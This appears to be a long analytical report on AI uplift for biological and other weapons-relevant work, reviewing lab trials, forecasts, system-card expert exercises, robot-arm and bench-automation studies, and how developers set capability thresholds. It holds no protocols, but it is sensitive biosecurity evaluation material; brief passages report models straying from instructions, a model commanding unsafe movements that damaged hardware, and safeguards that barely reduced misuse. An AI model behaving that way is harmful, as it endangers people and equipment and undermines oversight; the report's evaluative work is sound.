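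Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did slightly better on three of the other four tasks and slightly worse on one.

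None of these differences in success rates was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But a trial that compares several tasks is more likely to find a significant difference by chance, so this result is only suggestive.

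### Why so few completions leave the result uncertain

The result is fragile because only nine people completed the core tasks. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the completion rates would have been 6.5% with AI and 5.3% without, and AI would have seemed to help. Chance can easily move the totals by more than that. If every participant had a 6% chance of finishing, a group of 77 would produce between two and eight finishers about nine times in ten.

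Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in novices' success from 6.6% to about 12%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

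The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped, but the data are also compatible with it slightly reducing the chance of success. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

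The upper limit is the most useful of these numbers for judging risk. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.35 gives about 16%, so even at that limit more than four in five novices would have failed the core tasks in the time allowed. The estimate applies to mid-2025 models. It assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so that results from tasks many people finished can inform estimates for tasks few finished.

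The trial also shows that multiplying the success rates for separate tasks can greatly underestimate how many people complete all of them. Multiplying each group's rates on the three core tasks implies that about 2% of participants with AI and 1% of those without it would complete all three, but the actual shares were several times higher. This is partly because participants could attempt one core task only after succeeding at another. People who managed one difficult task also seem to have been more likely to manage the next.

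### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of one task.

This measure can show a benefit that the count of completions misses, especially when few participants finish, because it uses information about everyone. A participant who got halfway through a task counts as a failure in the main result but still adds to the evidence about steps.

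The figure of 21 out of 22 is still weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could complete a late step without the earlier ones. A few able people would therefore put their group ahead at many steps in a row. In a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have been especially useful at the start, when a beginner doesn't yet know what the job involves.

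Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison may understate AI's overall usefulness, because participants with AI access could credit several different models. But their opinion of AI also fell between the second week and the eighth, while participants without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that video can convey tacit knowledge, such as how to handle a sample or what healthy cells look like, better than text.

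Video may also explain why more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected far fewer, since beginners traditionally learn this skill from a mentor. Many novices with an internet connection and time to practise could evidently acquire tacit knowledge that once required personal contact, which fits Collins's point about the bread machine. The other tasks, however, proved harder for novices than experts and pilot tests had suggested.

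Participants did not always use AI well. All had four hours of training with it before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But heavier users were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so low use does not fully explain the small effect. Some of the models' advice was also wrong. On one task, people with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

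### What the laboratory trial left out

The organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a workplace or hide their work. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial therefore measured individual skills but did not test the systems integration that delayed so many weapons programmes.

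The trial also made the work harder than it might be in reality in other ways. Participants had only eight weeks, and they could not study at home or ask another person for advice. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, adds that a trial measures both a model's ability and people's skill at using it, and that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still thinks the result points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from written tests.

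The models are also old by now. METR counts four major releases during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading written test in biology, but it needed four people working full-time for over a year. Results of this quality will nearly always describe models that developers have already replaced.

A smaller laboratory study points in the same direction, but its evidence is much weaker. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts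 also stepped in when participants were stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot, and its observations are more informative than its totals. While preparing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak because they thought beginners would prefer it. It kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

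### What forecasters had expected

Before Active Site published its results, 77 people forecast them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all the core tasks, from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

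| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the result, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn. They mostly misjudged how well novices would do, rather than how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by a third, which happens to match the later estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that it would double success. With only 17 virologists, neither pattern is certain.

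The results changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Nearly half left their forecast unchanged. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median was 0.7%. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk from their initial estimate, which is consistent with the view that skill is one barrier among several.

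The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had just seen a disappointing result, and Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

### Tasks done at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 57 people with little biology experience. They were given questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several mid-2025 models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

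Novices in this study were about three and a half times as accurate with AI. Summaries usually give the increase as 4.16 times, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so when AI raises the chance of success, the odds rise by a larger factor than the chance does. Odds ratios are still useful for comparing the two trials because they put both on the same scale. In Active Site's trial, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for growing cells, the task where AI helped most clearly. The odds ratio for the computer-based work was more than twice this best laboratory result, although the tasks and participants also differed in many other ways.

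Novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison was uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Even so, beginners who reach such scores have a kind of help that once required years of study or a willing specialist.

AI made no difference on one long task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left AI little to add, because it usually helps by finding the right literature. They also report that they left out part of the instructions by mistake and that models sometimes refused to answer, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift in this study came from faster access to explicit knowledge.

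The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored only 25%. Participants who deferred more to the models' answers tended to get better results. Deferring makes sense on an exam where models beat most people, but it would be risky in a laboratory, where a confident mistake can ruin weeks of work. Even when participants said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

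Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The study was not designed to test safeguards, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence of how well they would resist openly harmful requests. Developers have changed their safeguards since mid-2025.

Writing laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, lies between answering questions and doing the work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models with tools such as web search could increasingly write feasible protocols, and that they had overtaken scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting. But OpenAI reported that one of its 2026 models scored 43.8% on a test of questions about protocols, below the experts' 54%.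 Models of the same generation can evidently score above experts on one test and below them on another, even when both tests seem to measure the same skill.

### Participants with doctorates

Trained people should be better than novices at noticing when a model is wrong, so AI may help them differently. Most of the recent evidence about trained people comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. Anthropic has an interest in the results, but it used outside experts as graders in several of these trials.

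For the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. None of the biologists had a background in biological weapons or defence. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average fatal errors |
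|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the group with Mythos Preview. But nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and even the best one had two fatal errors. As in the chain model, cutting the average number of fatal errors from 6.6 to 4.3 does not by itself turn a failure into a success. The reduction matters more to someone with the expertise to recognise the remaining errors.

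The people using Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. Everyone had 16 hours for the task, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. The extra day or ordinary variation between groups of ten may have affected errors as much as a change of model. Variation could also explain part of the improvement with Mythos Preview, but the extra day could not, because that group had only three days.

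In another trial for the same card, ten biologists used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological event. Graders did not consider any plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. The trial had no group without AI, so it measured the quality of the plans better than it measured uplift.

Results for Claude Mythos 5, two months later, were more mixed. Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reports significant uplift. With a control group of three, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the comparison. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled AI user, also wrote plans for biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

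The strongest sign of expert-level help came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

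Anthropic thinks this result suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but no team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how large that advantage would have been without it. The result also doesn't show that generalists do better, because if the six teams had finished in a random order, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. The graders estimated the working days by judgement, and nobody tested whether the plans would work in a field.

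A repeat of the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, reported in September 2026, supports the cautious reading. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, though one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. According to Anthropic, graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The specialists did notice technical points the model had missed. Across the two exercises, generalists with AI came close to specialists with AI on a written planning task, a larger effect than any in the laboratory trials.

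Three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed about how much it helped. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. Biology experts gave it a median of two, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts, partly because it made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch.

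This helps explain why it is hard to say who gains most. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic agreed that it was most useful in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may simply fail to see mistakes outside their own field. Zhang and colleagues found that novices can gain a lot on tasks with a clear answer. On long projects, the person has to notice when the model has gone wrong, and reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. A trained individual or an organised group is therefore probably more able than a lone novice to get a result from the same model. No trial described here compared trained scientists working at the bench with and without AI, which is where this difference would matter most.

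### Working with hardware

The closest evidence on how AI affects systems integration in machines is Project Fetch, which Anthropic ran in 2025, because biology trials reveal little about it. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics specialists, split into two teams of four and spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

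Each side had only one team, so the difference may reflect who was on which team. The participants also worked at an AI company and were used to solving technical problems, so they resemble an organised group with engineers more than a lone novice. If the time saving is real, its practical effect is larger than most effects seen in the biology laboratory, and it applies to work Gormley considered a major obstacle for missile programmes.

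However, the robot dog, like a guidance module, arrived with its parts already working together. The teams had to connect to it and give it a new task, and a day of fetching balls did not test whether they could make a new system work reliably.

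## Whether AI can do the remaining work itself

The first Project Fetch measured how much Claude helped people to program a robot dog. The second, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), examined what Claude could do with one on its own. This matters for how far the history of weapons programmes still applies, because MacKenzie and Spinardi, Gormley, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley all studied projects in which people needed the skills themselves. If software can write the control programs, work out why a machine has failed and run the machine itself, an actor might not need some of the skills that earlier programmes spent years acquiring.

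The public evidence comes from harmless work such as stacking bowls, pouring water and making a gel.

### General-purpose models and robot arms

Factory robots have long repeated movements that engineers programmed, but handling objects without such a program is harder. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested whether general-purpose language models could do it by controlling a pair of real robot arms. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google six tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. At each turn, the model received images from three cameras and chose a position, angle and opening for each gripper. Ordinary control software then moved the joints and limited how far an arm could travel at once. The model had 40 such actions per trial.

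Models earned partial credit for each subtask, such as 75% for putting three objects in the safe and 25% for closing the lid. The best models averaged 45% to 48% over 120 trials, mostly by getting partway through a task. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials. But in 180 attempts at the bottles, the models stood one upright only six times and never stood up two.

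Poor planning caused only a minority of the failures. The models usually chose a sensible next step, and the stronger ones noticed and compensated when an arm sagged or a camera angle misled them. The bowls' walls were too thin for the gripper's reading to show whether it was holding one, so the stronger models tried lifting the bowl to find out, the kind of trick people learn at the bench. Imprecision was a bigger problem. Even three of the stronger models closed their grippers on nothing in about a third of attempts, and one squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues conclude that current models can carry out a variety of tasks but are too imprecise and slow to complete them reliably within a practical number of actions.

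That conclusion depends partly on the limit of 40 actions, and Leet and colleagues expect a higher limit would almost certainly have improved completion rates. They also describe a study led by Mengzhao Jia that let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write programs for the arms as well as command them directly. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of the tasks, but each took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who needs a job done only once might accept delays that a factory could not.

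### A trend of four months

The models improved quickly. Leet and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the scores of the models that had set a new record when they came out. Between July and October 2026, the average score doubled every 53.9 days. The highest speed rose 4.4-fold, from 12.4 completed subtasks an hour by a model released in July to 54.4 by one released in September. The lowest cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38.

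Part of the gain in speed came from paying for a premium service, on which the fastest model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $4.51 per subtask. On the standard service, with the same reasoning setting, it completed 31.5 subtasks an hour, about 2.5 times the July speed, at $1.67 each. No model yet combines speed with skill. The model with the highest average score completed only 7.1 subtasks an hour, fewer than the July record.

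Four months of data are a weak basis for forecasting. They cover little more than two doublings, and the curve is based on a handful of record-setting models. The latest of these, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the previous best by 0.13 percentage points. When Leet and colleagues resampled their trials, the doubling time was around 53 days if that model counted as a record and around 42 if it did not. Their 95% interval, 36.1 to 59.5 days, accounts for chance differences between trials, but not for the choice of six tasks and one type of robot. One of the tested models, GPT-6 Astra, also graded all the trials from video.

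The shape of the curve is doubtful too. The scores fall into a weaker and a stronger group, so the curve may describe one jump between generations of models instead of steady growth. The score also cannot keep doubling, because its maximum is 100% and one more doubling from 48.4% would bring it to 96.8%.

Anthropic found less steady progress in its own robotics tests, most of which used simulated robots. Newer models improved most consistently when they gave high-level commands. When they controlled movements directly, only some clearly beat their predecessors. The two studies suggest that a test of robot control can be out of date within months, but they do not show when a model will be able to cap a pen reliably, let alone do delicate work that nobody has measured.

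### AI at the laboratory bench

Some of the 2026 laboratory studies took place entirely in simulation. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model partly on simulated laboratory work. In tests in other simulated laboratories, it had a higher average success rate than any system they compared it with. But the simulator that produced its laboratory training data represents liquid as a coloured shape, which moves to the second vessel once the software counts the pour as successful. A robot cannot learn how real liquid behaves from this data. Ren and colleagues write that people still do almost all of the physical work in an experiment.

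The gap between performance in simulation and on real robots can be large. Leet and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published robot-control systems on a set of simulated tasks. When they tried it on real robot arms, they stopped after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ran a real robot arm among ordinary laboratory instruments. It wrote its own programs, checked each step against a balance, a camera or another instrument, and saved what it might need again. In one task it had to divide water between two dishes. During the third run it measured about 0.8 grams still arriving after it had stopped the pour, so it saved a rule to stop that much earlier. It then filled both dishes correctly in the fourth and fifth runs, after failing to do so in each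 of the first three.

The model also connected an unfamiliar instrument without an engineer, which is a small piece of systems integration. It read the manufacturer's help files for the device, which measures electrical properties, wrote a program to operate it and completed a first measurement after 14.5 minutes, not counting waits for the human operator. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier team that spent more than a year developing a mobile-robot workflow around unmodified instruments, but the two jobs differed greatly in scope, so the comparison is little evidence of how much time the model saved.

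In the final task, the model combined programs from earlier tasks to make two samples of an electrically conductive gel. The run met all eight of the study's criteria, and one sample conducted as well as a gel the researchers made by hand.

People still set the tasks and the criteria for success, and provided safety checks that the model could not change. The operator refilled and exchanged vessels, changed cables and judged the results, and had to stop one run after the robot cracked a mould. Xu and colleagues used one bench and one operator, and ran each condition once.

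*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from experience on another real lab bench. With access to records of earlier attempts, the system adjusted the acidity of a solution in 48% less time, and its safety checks blocked 60% fewer of its proposed actions. People had designed both the checks and the basic skills that the AI combined.

AI systems do worse when they plan work for a whole laboratory. In another 2026 study, which Xu and colleagues cite, AI agents sent 607 protocols to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable.

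Answering written questions well does not reliably predict this kind of competence. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite a 2025 study of AI systems that operated an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Knowing the field did not reliably make the systems good at designing, running and analysing experiments. They also strayed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". Developers have since replaced those models, but Active Site's trial found a similar gap between models' scores on written tests and the help they gave novices in a laboratory.

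Better connections between AI and machines will not by themselves enable AI to do the remaining work. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common standard that lets AI agents find and operate laboratory and factory equipment. Zhu and Cai note that Anthropic and its partners supplied the demonstrations, and that some failures still needed an expert's physical insight. They add that a standard can pass on a machine's stated safety limits but cannot guarantee that they are accurate.

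### Two views of tacit knowledge

How much these results matter depends on what tacit knowledge is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers' safety assessments wrongly rely on it as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they hold that so-called tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities that someone can put into words, and that a model can then give guidance on each. Much of it would then be knowledge that nobody has recorded yet, which video, sensors and interactive help could capture and pass on. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also expects models to substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain. Revill and Jefferson claim only that communications technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

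Some scientists would welcome a system that records their laboratory's unwritten practices. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), junior researchers described struggling with these practices when no mentor was nearby. One participant imagined an AI that would notice a mistake and warn the next colleague who used the same protocol.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this view defines tacit knowledge too narrowly. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words. But people also have skills they are unaware of, teams know things that no single member fully knows, and an organisation's habits affect its results. AI-generated instructions are still explicit knowledge, and a user without enough expertise cannot tell when they are wrong.

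Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI, like laboratory kits, creates problems that take expertise to solve. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she cites a former student's finding that a PCR machine automates only the temperature changes and leaves people to deal with whatever goes wrong. The machine therefore replaces less skill than it seems to.

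Her best historical evidence is the Soviet institute that needed five years to produce another institute's weapon. Even after the designers arrived to help, the staff spent three years adapting the process to a different site, and the result differed from the original. Nobody knew beforehand what the staff would learn in those years, so even a perfect recording of the designers at work could not have taught it to them.

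Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that tacit knowledge is a real barrier today, but not a permanent one. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, experts have to calibrate automated laboratories separately for each new kind of work.

The two main positions lead to different predictions, though neither side has set them out in this form.

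| Situation | If tacit knowledge is mostly unrecorded | If new tools demand new expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets live help from AI | Results approach an expert's | The novice fails when the AI is wrong |
| AI meets an unfamiliar instrument | It learns from manuals and measurements | Problems arise that need an experienced person |
| A laboratory copies another's saved programs and notes | They work after small changes | They need long local adaptation |

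Evidence on live AI help is mixed. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that novices with AI-guided goggles produced results like those of experts. Cong, a professor on the project, said he couldn't tell the difference. That is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and Kourosh Darvish, a scientist outside the project, called for common standards to evaluate such systems. Active Site's trial found at most a modest benefit from chatbots but did not test continuous guidance through goggles. At Los Alamos, a video assistant told people to press a red button that did not exist, a failure Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict.

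The bench robots do better on unfamiliar instruments than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument suggests. She assumes that a person has to judge whether the AI is right, but in Xu and colleagues' study instrument readings provided much of that check. The model recorded its conclusion about what had happened, then took a reading that confirmed or contradicted it. This works when an instrument can give a quick, clear reading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that a machine could ever judge whether cells look healthy, which scientists learn to do by experience. Neither bench study used living material, so their results do not test that claim.

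Nobody seems to have tried the third situation in the table, although it would be the best test between the two views. Xu and colleagues name moving saved programs to other laboratories as a next step. The rule for stopping a pour in their study partly supports each view. The rule was unrecorded, and the model discovered it and wrote it down without a teacher. But it was also local, and by the fifth run the model had already changed the margin from 0.8 to 1.2 grams. If AI can adapt to a new site in a few hours of trial and error, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may be right that adaptation is always necessary but wrong about how long it has to take.

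AI might also change her argument about teams, because a single AI system that does several specialists' jobs can keep all its notes in one place. The bench studies are far too small to show whether this would replace the shared knowledge of a large organisation.

### What skill cannot supply

Even an AI with every necessary skill would need materials. Xu and colleagues supplied their model with an arm, instruments, vessels and ingredients, and the operator replenished them when asked. Safeguards on nuclear material and screening of DNA orders apply whether a person or a machine has the skill. Automation can also add to what an actor has to obtain, because robots are physical goods too.

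Much of the time that physical work takes is also fixed, however skilled the worker is. The gel run lasted 3 hours and 39 minutes, excluding waits for the operator, and set periods of heating and stirring took up 2 hours and 1 minute of that. The model's reasoning and programming and the arm's movements together took 1 hour and 28 minutes. By Amdahl's law, even if those had taken no time, the run would have been only about 1.7 times as fast (219 ÷ 131 minutes).

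Only repeated success can justify trusting the result. By the formula for judging a few successful trials, a single success in one trial is compatible with a reliability as low as 5%. AI could make it cheaper to repeat trials that are already inexpensive, such as pouring water, but it would not make expensive trials cheaper or conspicuous ones easier to hide.

AI can indirectly change how easily a group is detected. If AI lets the group work with fewer specialists, fewer people might report it. But its purchases and full-scale tests can still attract attention, and if it uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be monitoring its requests for misuse.

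## What uplift evaluations should measure

Developers strengthen monitoring and other safeguards as their models become more capable. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Uplift evaluations provide much of the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold, so a poor evaluation can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards or needlessly block legitimate research.

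### How developers turn results into decisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

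Anthropic applies different burdens of proof to CB-1 and CB-2. It says it can't be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it treats its recent models as if they do. For CB-2, it looks for weaknesses that would stop a model from replacing an expert. It found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave overconfident estimates.

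Whether a developer strengthens its safeguards after an evaluation can depend on its decision rule. Active Site's laboratory trial did not show that AI helped novices finish the core tasks, but it couldn't rule out that AI had doubled their chances. After such a result, a developer that acts only on proof of uplift would have done nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule uplift out would have strengthened its safeguards.

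OpenAI has used the more cautious rule. Its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with levels called High and Critical. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

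Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that these trigger an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level. To decide what to test, the company looks for scenarios in which a model could plausibly add to severe harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists, and uses them mainly to prioritize scenarios.

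The wording of a threshold matters as much as the evidence. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, a policy change listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Two months earlier, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

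In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model replaces experts and ignores other ways it might help. This is a good objection, because a model that saved an expert team a year of work could be dangerous without replacing anyone. But evaluators can design a trial around the new wording because it specifies an actor, a task and a comparison, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what counts as significant help. The CB-2 label also affects safeguards less than it might seem to, because Anthropic expanded the biological safeguards on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without deciding that the label applied to either.

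Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write research plans, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed the decision.

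Anthropic sets thresholds in advance for its automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed most of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, so the decision depends on expert opinion, for which it has published no equivalent threshold. Its experts rate uplift from zero to four, with four reserved for rare insights on par with those of a world-leading expert. Nobody has yet given a model a four. Anthropic could announce before the next evaluation how many fours, from how many experts, would count as reaching CB-2, which would make it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

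### Name the actor and the baseline

Because uplift depends on the actor and the baseline, evaluators should state both with every result. CB-2's definition, for example, compares a team that has the model with a team that has recruited a top specialist. Anthropic's team exercises could not make this comparison because every team had the model. A direct test would give some teams the model and others a leading specialist without it, then have graders compare their work without knowing which teams had the model.

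Participants' own estimates can't replace a control group. Seven of the nine people who gave an opinion on Mythos 5.1 said their task would have been impossible without the model, as did 27 of the 32 in the two scenarios for Mythos 5.2. They may be right, but no team attempted the work without it.

The baseline must also stay fixed from one model to the next. Suppose each new model raises a group's chance of success by 15% over the model before it. Comparing each model only with its predecessor will show a modest gain every time, but after ten models the chance will have roughly quadrupled (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4). Mowshowitz describes this kind of gradual change when he writes that "the frog continues to boil". Evaluators can guard against it by comparing a group using each new model with a group using the previous model and a group using no AI.

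Apart from access to AI, both groups should have everything a real actor would have, including the chance to ask other people for advice, which Active Site did not allow. The comparison would still isolate the effect of AI, and the success rates would be closer to those in practice.

### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity commentators responded to Active Site's trial by arguing that it studied the wrong people. People with training know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. On this view, novice uplift is a late warning, and a developer that waits for it will act only after help for experts has become dangerous. There is some historical support for this view, since Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

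The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, a country of 300 million has 300 such people, but the expected number among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates is 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to pose an equal threat.

Uplift, though, depends on how much AI adds to each group's chance of success. With the same numbers, suppose for illustration that AI raises a novice's chance from 0.001% to 0.01% and an expert's from 5% to 15%. The expected number of additional successes is 0.027 for novices (300 × 0.00009) and 0.02 for experts (0.2 × 0.1). Small changes to any of these inputs would reverse the order, and nobody knows the true values. The argument therefore cannot justify studying only one group.

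Experts may not benefit first, either. Some already know how to do the work, so AI helps them less, and experts who tested Anthropic's models found them most useful outside their own fields. The largest gains may go to people between amateurs and experts, such as someone with a first degree in a relevant subject who is good at using AI. Amateurs can also be more capable than their qualifications suggest. Brent and McKelvey discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who was not a chemist but succeeded in the complex chemical work of making an explosive.

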